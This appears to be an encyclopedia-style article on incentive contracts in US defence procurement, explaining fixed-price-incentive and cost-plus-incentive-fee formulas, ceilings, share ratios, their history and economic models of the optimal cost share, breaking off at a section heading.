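# Incentive contracts between fixed price and cost reimbursement

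## Fixed price, cost reimbursement and the contracts between them

In the most common form of incentive contract, a buyer and a contractor split the difference between the expected and actual cost of a job. This arrangement lies between two simpler ones. Under a fixed price, the buyer pays an agreed sum, and the contractor keeps whatever is left after doing the work or makes up the shortfall. Under cost reimbursement, the buyer covers the contractor's costs and usually adds a fee. The choice matters most for work that nobody has done before, so much of the practice, and of the writing about it, comes from weapons buying in the United States.

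Suppose both sides expect a job to cost $10 million and to earn the contractor $1 million in profit. Neither is sure of the cost, which might be $9 million or $12 million.

| Final cost | Fixed price of $11m | Cost plus a fixed fee of $1m | Difference from $10m shared 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9m | Buyer pays $11m; profit $2m | Buyer pays $10m; profit $1m | Buyer pays $10.5m; profit $1.5m |
| $10m | Buyer pays $11m; profit $1m | Buyer pays $11m; profit $1m | Buyer pays $11m; profit $1m |
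| $12m | Buyer pays $11m; loss $1m | Buyer pays $13m; profit $1m | Buyer pays $12m; profit nil |

If the job costs what was planned, the buyer pays the same amount under all three contracts. If the cost differs from the plan, the contractor absorbs the difference under the fixed price, the buyer absorbs it under cost plus a fixed fee, and they split it equally under the 50/50 share.

Cost reimbursement still places some limit on what the buyer must pay. *FAR Overhaul*, the 2026 text of Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR, the US government's purchasing rulebook), requires every cost-reimbursement contract to include an estimate of total cost, and a contractor that exceeds the estimate without approval does so at its own risk. The buyer in the example could therefore stop paying at $10 million, but the job would be unfinished, and the buyer would have to pay the other $2 million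 to complete it.

### One formula for all three

Each column of the table follows the same rule:

payment = K + (1 − s)X

The payment is K + (1 − s)X, where X is the audited cost of the work, K is a sum that the parties fix when they sign, and s is the contractor's share, the fraction of each extra dollar of cost that the contractor bears. The contractor's profit is therefore K − sX, which falls by s dollars for every dollar that the cost rises. Economists call this a linear cost-sharing contract because payment plotted against cost is a straight line.

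A fixed-price contract has s = 1 and K = $11 million, and a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract has s = 0 and K = $1 million. The 50/50 contract has s = 0.5 and K = $6 million. The parties do not bargain over the $6 million directly. K equals the target profit plus s times the target cost, which here is $1 million plus half of $10 million. The target cost is the cost that the parties agree at the outset and measure overruns from. *A Reappraisal of Cost Incentives in Defense Contracts* (Cross, 1966) gives the same expression with profit as a percentage of target cost. In the notation used here, its final price is (profit rate + s) × target cost + (1 − s) × actual cost.

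Most of the contracts that US agencies write can be placed on the line from s = 0 to s = 1. Firm-fixed-price contracts are at 1. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts are at 0, as are plain cost contracts, which reimburse a contractor such as a university but pay no fee. The fixed-price-incentive contract (FPI) and the cost-plus-incentive-fee contract (CPIF) are in between. Despite its name, an FPI contract is not necessarily nearer the fixed-price end than a CPIF contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) illustrates FPI with a contractor's share of 20 percent and CPIF with a share of 50 percent. The two types differ far from the target, where the share no longer stays constant. An FPI contract has a ceiling price, and once the formula reaches it, the contractor bears every further dollar of cost. A CPIF contract has a minimum and a maximum fee,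 and once the fee reaches either limit, the buyer bears every further change in cost.

The term "cost-sharing contract" has a narrower meaning in the FAR than in economics. Under the FAR's version, the buyer reimburses an agreed portion of cost and pays no fee, so K is zero and the contractor is certain to lose money on the contract itself. In the Congressional Research Service's example, the government pays 60 percent of the cost of a missile prototype, and the contractor accepts because it hopes to sell the missile later. A fixed-price contract with economic price adjustment keeps s at 1 for most purposes but moves named risks, such as the price of materials, to the buyer.

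No formula places the cost-plus-award-fee contract (CPAF) on the line between fixed price and cost reimbursement. The buyer reimburses cost and then sets part of the fee by judging the contractor's performance, including cost control. An overrun may well reduce the fee, but the amount is unknown until the buyer decides.

Logically, s can also be below 0 or above 1. Cross notes in a footnote that a government could reward savings so heavily that it would pay more for a job that cost the contractor less, which would put s above 1. Contracts with s below 0 have a long history, and a good deal of law deals with them.

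### Effort, knowledge and risk

Where a contract falls on the line matters because the contractor influences the cost and usually knows more about it than the buyer does. If costs depended only on luck, s would just determine who bears the risk.

The problem of influence is called moral hazard. The contractor chooses its effort unobserved, and effort is a burden to it. Suppose the contractor in the example could cut $1 million from the cost of the job through extra effort that it values at $400,000 and cannot bill. Under the fixed price it keeps the whole $1 million, so it makes the effort. Under cost plus a fixed fee it keeps none of the saving, so it does not. With a 50 percent share of the saving it gains $500,000 and still makes the effort, but with a 20 percent share it gains only $200,000 and does not.

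Adverse selection arises when the buyer cannot tell whether a contractor's costs are low or high. Suppose some contractors can do the job for $9 million and others need $10 million. A fixed price of $11 million, which a $10 million firm will accept, gives that firm a profit of $1 million and a $9 million firm a profit of $2 million. The extra $1 million is an information rent, profit that a low-cost contractor earns because the buyer cannot tell it from a high-cost one. The rent falls to $500,000 under the 50/50 contract with the same target, and to zero under cost plus a fixed fee.

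A risk-averse firm prefers a certain profit of $1 million to a gamble that averages $1 million. It wants a higher expected payment to accept the gamble, and the extra amount is the risk premium. Cross describes a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract as partly an insurance policy that protects the contractor against overruns, and a fixed-price contract as the same kind of policy for the government. He estimated that the government had historically paid around 2.5 percent of target cost to move a contractor from a fixed fee to an incentive contract with a 20 percent share. On the $10 million job that would be $250,000, paid whether or not the contractor then saved anything.

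A higher share therefore induces more effort but also raises rents and the risk premium, and it is at least plausible that the best contract lies between fixed price and cost reimbursement.

X is the contractor's allowable cost, the part of its spending that the contract and the buyer's accounting rules accept. According to the Congressional Research Service, an allowable cost must be reasonable, belong to the contract in question, and satisfy the accounting standards and the terms of the deal. Buyers and contractors have long disputed which costs qualify. Roser (1984), in *Cost-Plus-Percentage-of-Costs in Government Contracts*, collects rulings on contracts from the First World War. The Court of Claims accepted the cost of "expediters", men whom a builder sent round the country to find labour and hurry up materials, but rejected interest on loans. The Comptroller of the Treasury rejected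 the cost of a small publication meant to raise the workers' morale.

What counts as contract cost also matters for s, the firm's share of that cost. Cross gives the example of a weapons maker that keeps engineers on the payroll between projects. If it can add a refinement that puts them to work, their salaries become contract cost, though the firm would have paid them anyway. If the refinement adds $1 million to X, including $300,000 for the idle engineers, and s is 0.2, the buyer reimburses $800,000 while the firm spends only $700,000 more. The firm therefore gains $100,000 by raising the contract's cost. Cross concluded that effective shares were probably well below the written ones.

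### Cost plus a percentage of cost

If the fee is a percentage of actual cost rather than a fixed sum, the contractor earns more by spending more. With a 10 percent fee, the example job yields $1 million of profit at a cost of $10 million and $1.2 million at $12 million. In the formula, K is zero and s, the contractor's share of an overrun, is −0.1.

The U.S. Code bars this arrangement for civilian agencies, and a parallel provision bars it for the military. *FAR Overhaul* extends the ban to subcontracts under every kind of prime contract except firm fixed price. The exception makes sense because a prime contractor with a firm fixed price absorbs whatever its subcontractors charge.

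The rule can be hard to apply because a percentage fee can take many forms. Roser sets out the four-part test used by the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office. A contract breaks the rule if it sets a percentage rate in advance, the rate applies to actual costs, the contractor's entitlement is uncertain at signing, and that entitlement rises as costs rise. A fee of 7 percent of *estimated* cost is allowed, because overspending does not change it. The Agency for International Development broke the rule with a contract to maintain aircraft in Burma, under which it paid a "management fee" in steps: $250 for monthly costs up to $5,000, $750 for costs up to $10,000, and so on. The agency argued that these were several different fixed fees, but the auditors disagreed because the contractor still gained from higher costs.

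The leading Supreme Court case, *Muschany v. United States* (1945), reached the opposite result on facts that look worse. An agent buying land for a munitions plant earned a 5 percent commission on the price of each parcel, and so earned more when the government paid more. The Court found no violation because the government knew the full price of each parcel before it accepted the offer. On that reading, the ban targets open-ended costs, and a bad incentive in an agent's pay is not enough to violate it.

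### From wartime cost-plus to shared overruns

Cost-plus contracts came from the building trades. Roser finds them in American court reports by the late nineteenth century, including an 1894 New York case in which the judges let a builder add 10 percent to subcontractors' bills as well as to his own labour and materials. The US government adopted them in the First World War. Ragothaman (2023), in *U.S. Government Begins Using Cost-Plus Contracts*, writes that the National Defense Act of 1916 formally legalised them after some years of limited use. Many firms would not quote a lump sum for aircraft or large guns they had never made, and those that did often added enormous allowances for unexpected costs.

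Percentage fees got production moving but drew objections almost at once. In July 1917 a conference of government departments concluded that the interests of the two sides were "inevitably opposed if the profit is based on a percentage of cost". Congress banned such fees for war housing in 1918 and, in a series of acts from 1940, for military contracts generally, while permitting fixed fees of up to 6 or 7 percent of estimated cost. This raised s from below zero only to zero. *Profit Limitation Controls Prior to the Present War*, a law article from the Second World War, noted that a fixed dollar fee gives no reason to reduce cost either.

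The fixed fee nevertheless dominated the next two decades of weapons development. Cost-reimbursement contracts rose from 12.7 percent of defence procurement above $10,000 in fiscal year 1952 to 40.9 percent in 1959, according to *Adapting to Flexible Response*, the OSD Historical Office's history of Pentagon acquisition in the 1960s. The economists Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer found that developing 12 major weapon systems had cost on average about 3.2 times the original estimate.

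Incentive contracts, which usually let the contractor keep 10 to 20 percent of any saving, already existed, and Congress distrusted them. At a hearing in 1960, Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, asked why no commercial firm bought this way if it was such a good idea. Graeme Bannerman, the Pentagon's director of procurement policy, answered that commercial firms do not buy missiles that have never been on a production line, and that they know costs far better than the government can. His answer is fair, but it concedes Vinson's main point that the government was setting a target for something whose cost it did not know.

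Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, sided with Bannerman. In March 1962 his department limited cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts to research, studies and the most uncertain development work, and told its buyers to use incentive contracts for most new weapons. By July 1964 the fixed-fee share had fallen to 12.3 percent, from 38 percent in 1961. The first cost-plus-award-fee contract dates from the same year. But in 1968 the Logistics Management Institute, which advised the Pentagon, reported "no compelling evidence that cost incentives are working". US agencies still use these contract types, although fixed prices have been the federal default since 2026.

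By then the Pentagon had worked out an order for using these contracts over a weapon's life. The OSD Historical Office describes the normal order as cost plus fixed fee for early research, CPIF for development and early prototypes, FPI for late development and the first production run, and firm fixed price for the last production run. The contractor bore more of the risk as the cost became easier to predict.

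In construction, the American builder Frank Gilbreth was promoting a "cost-plus-a-fixed-sum" contract in 1907 as an alternative to both fixed and guaranteed maximum prices. The best-known incentive contract in British construction is the target contract in the NEC family, which the Institution of Civil Engineers first published in 1993. The client and contractor agree a target and divide any saving or excess by percentages written into the contract, an arrangement the industry calls pain and gain share. The percentages can differ from one band of cost to the next, so s can change with the size of the overrun.

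### The types compared

| Contract | Who bears an overrun | What the profit or fee depends on | What the buyer must audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm fixed price | Contractor (s = 1) | Agreed price less actual cost | No costs, to settle the price |
| Fixed-price incentive (FPI) | Both, by formula; contractor alone once the price reaches the ceiling | Final cost against target cost | Final cost |
| Cost plus incentive fee (CPIF) | Both, by formula; buyer alone once the fee reaches its minimum | Allowable cost against target cost | Allowable cost |
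| Cost plus award fee (CPAF) | Buyer, though the fee may suffer | Buyer's judgement of performance | Allowable cost, plus a review of performance |
| Cost plus fixed fee | Buyer (s = 0) | Fixed at signing unless the work changes | Allowable cost |
| Cost-sharing contract (FAR sense) | Both, in fixed proportions | No fee | Allowable cost |
| Cost plus a percentage of cost (barred in US federal contracting) | Buyer, who also pays more fee (s below 0) | Actual cost | Allowable cost, and whether the contractor inflated it |

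## How target, share and ceiling set the final price

The parties to a fixed-price-incentive (firm target) contract, or FPIF, agree on a target cost, a target profit, a ceiling price and a share ratio when they sign. Unless the buyer changes the work, the final price depends only on what the work costs. The target price is the target cost plus the target profit. US contracts put the buyer's part of the share ratio first. Under an 80/20 ratio, the buyer bears 80 cents of each extra dollar of cost and the contractor bears 20 cents, so the contractor's share, s, is 0.2.

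For example, a contract with a target cost of $100 million, a target profit of $10 million, a ceiling price of $120 million and a 50/50 share has a target price of $110 million. If the work costs $90 million, the contractor keeps half of the $10 million saving, so its profit rises to $15 million and the buyer pays $105 million. If the work costs $110 million, the contractor absorbs half of the overrun, so its profit falls to $5 million and the buyer pays $115 million. If the work costs $130 million, the sharing formula would give a price of $125 million, but the buyer pays only the ceiling of $120 million and the contractor loses $10 million.

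| Final cost | Price, 50/50 share | Profit, 50/50 share | Price, 80/20 share | Profit, 80/20 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90m | $105m | $15m | $102m | $12m |
| $100m | $110m | $10m | $110m | $10m |
| $110m | $115m | $5m | $118m | $8m |
| $112.5m | $116.25m | $3.75m | $120m | $7.5m |
| $120m | $120m | nil | $120m | nil |
| $130m | $120m | loss of $10m | $120m | loss of $10m |

In symbols, the price is the smaller of two amounts:

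target price + (1 − s) × (X − target cost), or the ceiling price

The first amount is the linear contract K + (1 − s)X in another form, with K equal to $60 million in the 50/50 case. An FPIF contract limits the price, but *FAR Overhaul* specifies that it has no ceiling or floor on profit. A contractor that did this job for $60 million would therefore earn $30 million.

The buyer pays interim billing prices until the final cost is known. Either side can ask to adjust these prices, within the ceiling, once the final price looks likely to differ substantially from the target. The parties then negotiate the final cost from the contractor's accounts and settle the difference between the final price and what the buyer has already paid.

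### The point of total assumption

The ceiling affects the contractor before the cost reaches the ceiling price. Each dollar of overrun adds 1 − s dollars to the price, which starts at the target price and can rise only as far as the ceiling. Dividing the room left under the ceiling by the buyer's share gives the overrun that uses it up. The cost at which this happens is the point of total assumption:

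point of total assumption = target cost + (ceiling price − target price) / buyer's share

The price reaches the ceiling at a cost of 100 + 10/0.5, or $120 million, with the 50/50 share, and at 100 + 10/0.8, or $112.5 million, with the 80/20 share. The contractor with the 80/20 share still has $7.5 million in profit at that point, but it pays all further costs itself, so another $7.5 million of cost would reduce its profit to zero.

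A contractor with a smaller share of the overrun reaches the point of total assumption sooner, because the buyer pays more of each extra dollar and its payments reach the ceiling at a lower cost. In the 50/50 contract, this point happens to fall at the cost where profit runs out, because half of a $20 million overrun uses up the $10 million target profit. With a 40/60 share, the contractor starts losing money at a cost of about $117 million, while the buyer goes on sharing the overrun until $125 million.

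Buyers usually state the ceiling as a percentage of target cost, but it limits the price, which includes profit. The percentage therefore doesn't show where the buyer stops sharing overruns. In the 80/20 contract, with a ceiling of 120 percent, the buyer stops sharing when cost is 12.5 percent over target, not 20 percent.

Raising the ceiling raises the point of total assumption but changes nothing for a contractor whose costs are below target. An example on Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, has a target cost of $10 million, a target profit of $1 million and a 70/30 share. The point of total assumption is about $10.7 million with a ceiling of 115 percent and about $12.9 million with a ceiling of 130 percent. If the work costs $12 million, the contractor loses $500,000 under the lower ceiling and earns $400,000 under the higher one.

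### The range of a cost-plus-incentive-fee formula

A CPIF contract uses the same kind of share but limits the fee instead of the price:

fee = target fee + s × (target cost − X), within the minimum and maximum fees

Suppose the target cost is $100 million, the target fee is $8 million, the maximum fee is $12 million, the minimum is $3 million and the share is 80/20.

| Allowable cost | Fee | Total paid by the buyer |
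|---|---|---|
| $70m | $12m | $82m |
| $80m | $12m | $92m |
| $90m | $10m | $100m |
| $100m | $8m | $108m |
| $110m | $6m | $116m |
| $125m | $3m | $128m |
| $140m | $3m | $143m |

The fee can rise by $4 million from its target. At 20 cents for each dollar saved, the contractor earns that increase with savings of $20 million, so the fee stops rising once the cost falls to $80 million. It can fall by $5 million, which takes an overrun of $25 million, so it stops falling at $125 million. Contracting staff call the interval between these two costs the range of incentive effectiveness. Its ends are:

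lower end = target cost − (maximum fee − target fee) / s

upper end = target cost + (target fee − minimum fee) / s

These formulas divide by the contractor's share because the CPIF limits apply to what the contractor earns. The formula for the point of total assumption divides by the buyer's share because the FPIF ceiling limits what the buyer pays.

A buyer that wants a strong incentive over a wide range of costs has to let the fee vary a lot. If the parties in the example kept the same minimum and maximum fees but moved to a 50/50 share, the formula would apply only to costs between $92 million and $110 million. The contractor would have more reason to save within that range, but a modest overrun or underrun would push the cost outside it.

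### What happens past the limit

Under FPIF and CPIF contracts with the same 80/20 share, the contractor bears 20 percent of a small overrun. On a larger overrun, the contractor's share, s, jumps from 0.2 to 1 past the FPIF contract's point of total assumption, but drops from 0.2 to 0 past the upper end of the CPIF contract's range. The FPIF contractor also keeps 20 percent of all savings, while the CPIF contractor gets nothing for savings beyond the lower end of the range.

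A contractor that is unsure of the final cost will take these jumps into account before it reaches them. Suppose it thinks the work is equally likely to cost $110 million or $130 million, and it can find a way to save $1 million in either case. Under the 80/20 FPIF contract above, the saving is worth $200,000 to the contractor in the first case and the full $1 million in the second, an average of $600,000. Under the CPIF contract, it is worth $200,000 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of $100,000. The contractor's written share is 20 percent in both contracts, but its average gain from the saving is six times as large under the FPIF contract.

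The jump to s = 1 has a drawback for the buyer. *FAR Overhaul* lets the parties adjust the ceiling price only through clauses that cover stated circumstances, such as a change in the work. A contractor past the point of total assumption recovers nothing more for the original work, so it has a strong motive to argue that part of its cost comes from a change the buyer ordered. A CPIF contractor has less to gain from that argument because the buyer reimburses its costs anyway, though a higher target cost could still restore some of its fee.

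### A price cap, a fee cap and a funding limit

People in contracting use "ceiling" for limits that have very different effects. *FAR Overhaul* uses it for both the ceiling price of an FPIF contract and the "ceiling value" of a cost-reimbursement contract. The second is easy to mistake for a promise that the job will cost no more than that amount.

The FPIF ceiling caps the price of the finished work. If the cost passes the ceiling, the contractor must still deliver and pay for the rest of the original work.

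The maximum fee in a CPIF contract limits the contractor's reward only when the cost is far below target, so it does not protect the buyer against an overrun. In the example, the buyer pays $143 million if the work costs $140 million, even though the contract has both a maximum and a minimum fee.

The funding limit caps what the buyer must spend before it makes another decision. The standard US clause, *52.232-20 Limitation of Cost*, requires the contractor to use its best efforts to finish within the estimated cost, which excludes the fee. The contractor must give written notice when it expects total spending to pass 75 percent of the estimate within the next 60 days. On a $100 million estimate, a contractor that had spent $60 million and expected to spend another $16 million in the next 60 days would have to give notice. The contractor must also give notice whenever it expects the total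 to exceed the estimate or fall substantially below it. Each notice must include a revised estimate.

Once the cost reaches the estimate, the government can stop paying and the contractor can stop working, even if the job is unfinished. This changes only when the contracting officer, the official with authority over the contract, raises the estimate in writing. Encouragement from anyone else does not raise it, nor does an order for extra work unless it expressly includes an increase. If the contractor keeps working without this notice and the estimate is later raised, the costs already incurred above the old estimate normally become allowable. If the estimate is not raised, the two sides negotiate how to divide the property produced or bought under the contract, based on the share of the cost each has borne.

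If the estimate in the CPIF example equals the target cost of $100 million, the fee formula applies between $100 million and $125 million only if the buyer agrees to fund an overrun. At $100 million, the buyer can either stop and accept unfinished work or keep reimbursing costs, recovering 20 cents of each further dollar through the lower fee. The buyer doesn't face this choice under the FPIF contract, so a buyer that badly needs the finished product is much safer with a price ceiling, provided the contractor can afford the loss.

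### Gordon Rule's flat contract

A fixed-price-incentive contract can provide little incentive. At the end of 1976 Gordon Rule, the US Navy official who had to approve its significant contracts, held a meeting about a contract for nuclear cruisers. He put a chart of an FPIF contract on the table and said, "Look how flat it is." According to Wifcon, the target cost was $76 million, the target profit was $9.7 million and the ceiling price was $101 million, or 133 percent of target cost. The share was 95/5 for costs within 15 percent of the target ($64.6 million to $87.4 million) and 90/10 outside that band.

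Because the contract had two share ratios for overruns, the point of total assumption takes two steps to calculate. The target price was $85.7 million. The Navy bore 95 percent of the first $11.4 million of overrun, which would have raised the price to $96.53 million, $4.47 million below the ceiling. With the Navy then bearing 90 percent, another $4.97 million of cost would have raised the price to the ceiling. The point of total assumption was therefore a cost of about $92.4 million, at which the contractor would still have made a profit of $8.6 million.

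| Final cost | Profit under Rule's contract | Profit with a 70/30 share and 125 percent ceiling | Profit under cost plus a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60m | $10.73m | $14.5m | $9.7m |
| $76m | $9.7m | $9.7m | $9.7m |
| $85m | $9.25m | $7.0m | $9.7m |
| $90m | $8.87m | $5.0m | $9.7m |
| $95m | $6.0m | nil | $9.7m |
| $101m | nil | loss of $6.0m | $9.7m |

Rule argued that this was really a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, and the figures support him over most of the table. A $22.8 million increase in cost, from $64.6 million to $87.4 million, reduced the contractor's profit by only $1.14 million. The firm gained just $50,000 for each $1 million it saved, so it had little reason to pursue savings that took any real effort to find.

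But he was wrong about large overruns. After an overrun of about 22 percent, the contractor would have paid all further costs, and it could not have stopped work as a contractor can at a funding limit. The contract worked like cost reimbursement for the overruns the parties were likely to consider and like a fixed price for larger ones. The Navy still had protection against a disastrous overrun, but it had given up nearly all of the contractor's incentive to avoid an ordinary one.

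The first Trident submarine contract, from 1974, was looser still. Its target cost was $253 million, its target profit was $32.4 million and its ceiling was $384 million, or 152 percent of target cost. The share was 95/5 for roughly the first $27 million of overrun and 85/15 after that. The point of total assumption was therefore about $366 million, so the Navy would have shared any overrun up to 45 percent, and the shipbuilder would still have made a profit of about $18 million at that point. The commander of the Naval Ship Systems Command agreed with people who told him that this was a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract under another name. Rule objected that nobody who believed the target cost would agree to such terms.

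Wifcon treats a ceiling above 135 percent as excessive. It also objects to a share of 95/5 or 100/0 that extends from about 10 percent below the target to 10 percent above it, because the contractor then gains or loses almost nothing across the most likely costs. Both checks are sensible. Rule's contract passes the check on the ceiling but fails the one on the share, which shows that a moderate ceiling can accompany a very weak incentive.

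A contract's label has mattered more since April 2026. The White House's executive order *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026) makes fixed-price contracts the default and requires written justification for other types. The agency head must approve the largest of these other contracts, which for the military means those above $100 million. Research and early development of major systems are exempt from that approval.

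It is not entirely clear whether an FPIF contract counts as fixed-price under the order. The order adopts the definition in Part 16 of the FAR, but its opening section describes fixed prices as ones that buyers generally do not adjust for the contractor's costs, and an FPIF formula makes that adjustment. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) considered the scope uncertain but thought it potentially included incentive contracts. The current *FAR Overhaul* also suggests that FPIF contracts count, since it describes an FPI contract as a fixed-price contract and requires the new justification for contracts that are "other than fixed-price". However, it separately states that FPI contracts need no justification if their incentives rest solely on factors other than cost, which might imply that other FPI contracts do. If FPIF contracts count as fixed-price, which is the more natural reading, a buyer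 could write a contract like Rule's without the approval that a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract of the same size would need, even if the two paid almost the same amounts at every likely cost.

### The 120 percent ceiling and the 50/50 share

The official starting point for US defence buyers is much tighter than Rule's contract. The earlier defence regulation, *216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts*, required contracting officers to "pay particular attention" to share lines and ceilings, with a 120 percent ceiling and a 50/50 share as the point of departure. Applied to Rule's target cost and profit, those terms would have put the ceiling at $91.2 million and the point of total assumption at $87 million, where the contractor's profit would have been $4.2 million.

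The two numbers remain, but with less force, under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026), which took effect on 16 March 2026. The regulation itself now only refers the reader to accompanying guidance. That guidance, which carries over most of its text from the earlier *PGI 216.403-1 Fixed-price incentive (firm target) contracts*, asks contracting officers to "consider" the same two numbers as a starting point for share lines and ceilings, and repeats that neither is mandatory. *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), issued in June, told agencies to update their versions of Part 16 by 15 July, so the March wording may change.

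Under the guidance, the buyer should set the target cost so that an overrun and an underrun are equally likely, and the contractor should have a high probability of finishing within 120 percent of it. The guidance bases equal shares on these equal odds, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If costs are as likely to fall below the target as to exceed it, by similar amounts, the contractor's expected gain or loss from sharing is about zero whether its share is 20 percent or 50 percent. The odds help to show whether the target is fair, but the choice of share depends on how much the contractor's effort matters and how much risk it can bear.

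The Department of War advises a lower ceiling when a contractor already has fixed-price agreements with its suppliers, because less of the target cost is likely to change. If those agreements cover half of a $100 million target cost, a ceiling of 120 percent of target cost allows for a 40 percent overrun on the other $50 million. If a subcontract is itself an FPIF contract with a 50/50 share, a dollar of overrun by the subcontractor adds only 50 cents to the main contractor's cost. If the main contract also has a 50/50 share, the government and the main contractor each pay 25 cents of that dollar and the subcontractor pays 50 cents, as long as neither contract has reached its ceiling.

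The same guidance advises against FPIF when the cost risk is so great that no ceiling would be realistic. It suggests considering FPIF in production if actual costs under earlier firm-fixed-price contracts differed from the negotiated costs by more than 3 or 4 percent. The Pentagon therefore seems to regard even fairly small forecasting errors as a reason to share cost.

### Successive targets

When the parties cannot set a reliable target at signing but expect to have the information soon after work begins, *FAR Overhaul* allows an FPI contract with successive targets. The parties agree at the outset on an initial target cost and profit, a ceiling price, and a point in production at which they will negotiate a firm target cost. They also agree on a formula for calculating the firm target profit from that cost, within a set maximum and minimum.

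A buyer and contractor might start with a target cost of $100 million and a target profit of $10 million, and agree that the firm target profit will fall by 10 cents for each dollar by which the firm target cost exceeds the initial one, down to a floor of $8 million. If the first units show that $115 million is a more realistic target cost, the firm target profit becomes $8.5 million. The contractor loses $1.5 million of target profit because its initial estimate was low, compared with $7.5 million under a 50/50 share. The original ceiling price still limits what the buyer will pay.

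## Choosing the share: risk against effort

Economists first treated the choice of the contractor's share, s, as a trade-off, because a larger share induces more effort but also raises the risk premium.

Suppose a job would cost $120 million on average if the contractor made no special effort. Effort lowers the cost one for one, so e is both the amount of effort and the saving in millions of dollars. The effort costs the contractor ke²/2, which it cannot bill. Luck then moves the cost up or down by an amount that averages zero and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

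X = 120 − e + luck

The contractor's profit is K − sX, so another dollar of savings earns it s dollars. The same dollar costs it ke in effort, which rises as the easy savings run out. It stops when the two are equal:

e = s/k

If k is 0.05, a contractor with a fixed price saves $20 million, one with a 50 percent share saves $10 million, and one with full reimbursement saves nothing.

When luck changes the cost, the contractor's profit changes by s times as much, so the variance of profit is s²σ². Assume that the contractor has constant risk aversion r, so its dislike of a given gamble doesn't depend on how rich it is. Its risk premium is then rs²σ²/2. With r = 0.02 and money counted in millions, it would want an extra $1 million to accept a fixed price (s = 1) when σ is $10 million, and an extra $16 million when σ is $40 million.

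The contractor will not sign unless K covers its effort and its risk premium, so the buyer pays for both. A buyer that is indifferent to risk should therefore choose the share that maximises the saving less these two costs:

s/k − s²/(2k) − rs²σ²/2

Raising s slightly adds savings at the rate 1/k and adds costs at the rate s/k + rsσ². The two rates are equal when

s* = 1/(1 + rkσ²)

The economist Bengt Holmström derives the same expression in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), for an agent who receives a share of output. With k = 0.05 and r = 0.02, the best share is 0.91 when σ is 10 and 0.38 when σ is 40.

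| Contractor's share | Expected saving | Cost of effort | Risk premium, σ = 10 | Net gain, σ = 10 | Risk premium, σ = 40 | Net gain, σ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nil | nil | nil | nil | nil | nil |
| 0.20 | $4.00m | $0.40m | $0.04m | $3.56m | $0.64m | $2.96m |
| 0.38 | $7.60m | $1.44m | $0.14m | $6.01m | $2.31m | $3.85m |
| 0.50 | $10.00m | $2.50m | $0.25m | $7.25m | $4.00m | $3.50m |
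| 0.91 | $18.20m | $8.28m | $0.83m | $9.09m | $13.25m | loss of $3.33m |
| 1 | $20.00m | $10.00m | $1.00m | $9.00m | $16.00m | loss of $6.00m |

When σ is 10, a fixed price is only $90,000 worse for the buyer than the best share and would probably save more than that in auditing. When σ is 40, a fixed price is worse than full reimbursement, because the premium and the effort together cost more than the effort saves. No buyer knows r or k precisely, but small errors in the share matter little in either case. A buyer that chose 0.50 instead of 0.38 for the riskier job would lose only $350,000.

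The share falls as r, σ or k rises. When k is high, the contractor soon runs out of easy savings, so a stronger incentive produces little extra effort but adds just as much risk for the contractor as it would if k were low.

### Weitzman's formula

Frederic Scherer, in *The Theory of Contractual Incentives for Cost Reduction* (1964), had already analysed how far a contractor would cut costs under a given share, weighing the profit from each saving against what the saving cost the firm in other ways. Weitzman (1980), in *Efficient Incentive Contracts*, asked which share the buyer should offer. His trade-off does not require a bell curve or constant risk aversion, and can be written as

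s* = 1/(1 + R/E)

E measures the contractor's control over cost. It is the percentage by which expected cost falls when the contractor's share rises by 1 percent, say from 50 percent to 50.5 percent. R measures the price of risk. A contractor that takes on a slightly larger share wants K to rise by the extra cost it expects to bear, plus a premium for the uncertainty. R is that premium divided by the extra expected cost.

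If the job is equally likely to go well or badly, the formula becomes

s* = 1/(1 + z(β − 1)/(β + 1))

β is the value to the contractor of an extra dollar when the job goes badly, divided by its value when the job goes well. It equals 1 for a contractor that is indifferent to risk, which makes the best share 1. The other term, z, is the cost swing as a percentage of expected cost, divided by the same E.

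Weitzman put rough values for defence work into this formula and got a share of 86 percent, far above the 10 to 20 percent that was usual in American incentive contracts around 1960. Many pairs of values give that figure, including z = 0.5 and β = 2. These would describe a job that costs either $90 million or $110 million and a contractor whose expected cost falls by 0.2 percent for each 1 percent rise in its share, and which values a dollar twice as much in the bad outcome as in the good one.

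The formula gives a low share only when z is large. However much the contractor fears risk, (β − 1)/(β + 1) stays below 1, so with z at 0.5 the best share is above two-thirds. A share of 30 percent with β at 2 requires a z of 7. On the $90 million or $110 million job, a 1 percent rise in the share would then reduce expected cost by only about 0.014 percent. In this model, low shares make sense mainly for a contractor that can barely influence its costs, and such a contractor won't save much under any incentive contract.

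Weitzman was cautious about the 86 percent figure. The parameters were guesses, and they are hard to guess well because β and E both change with the share. A larger share widens the gap between the contractor's good and bad outcomes, which raises β. The formula is therefore more useful for checking a proposed share than for producing one.

He also ignored ceilings, which can raise a contractor's average share of a saving well above the written share. In the earlier 80/20 FPIF example, the average share was 60 percent. Such clauses may explain some of the gap between 86 percent and the shares in actual contracts, though the fee limits in CPIF contracts have the opposite effect.

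His third caveat is that the best share depends on how effort and luck combine. The best share is lower if effort cuts the cost by a fixed number of dollars, as in the simple model, than if it cuts the cost by a percentage. This is probably because a percentage cut saves more dollars when the job goes badly, which is when the contractor most wants them. Effort then acts as a kind of insurance, so the contractor responds more strongly to a higher share.

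Leotta (2008), in *Cost Overruns and Defense Contracting*, applied Weitzman's model to two American weapons development programmes and argued that incentive fees had not been effective in eliminating overruns in development. That is a fair criticism of anyone who expected the fees to eliminate overruns, but overruns alone don't show that a share was wrong. In the simple model, if the parties set the target at the expected cost, bad luck causes an overrun about half the time even under the best possible contract. A lower target makes overruns more common, whatever the share.

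### Paying separately for outside risks

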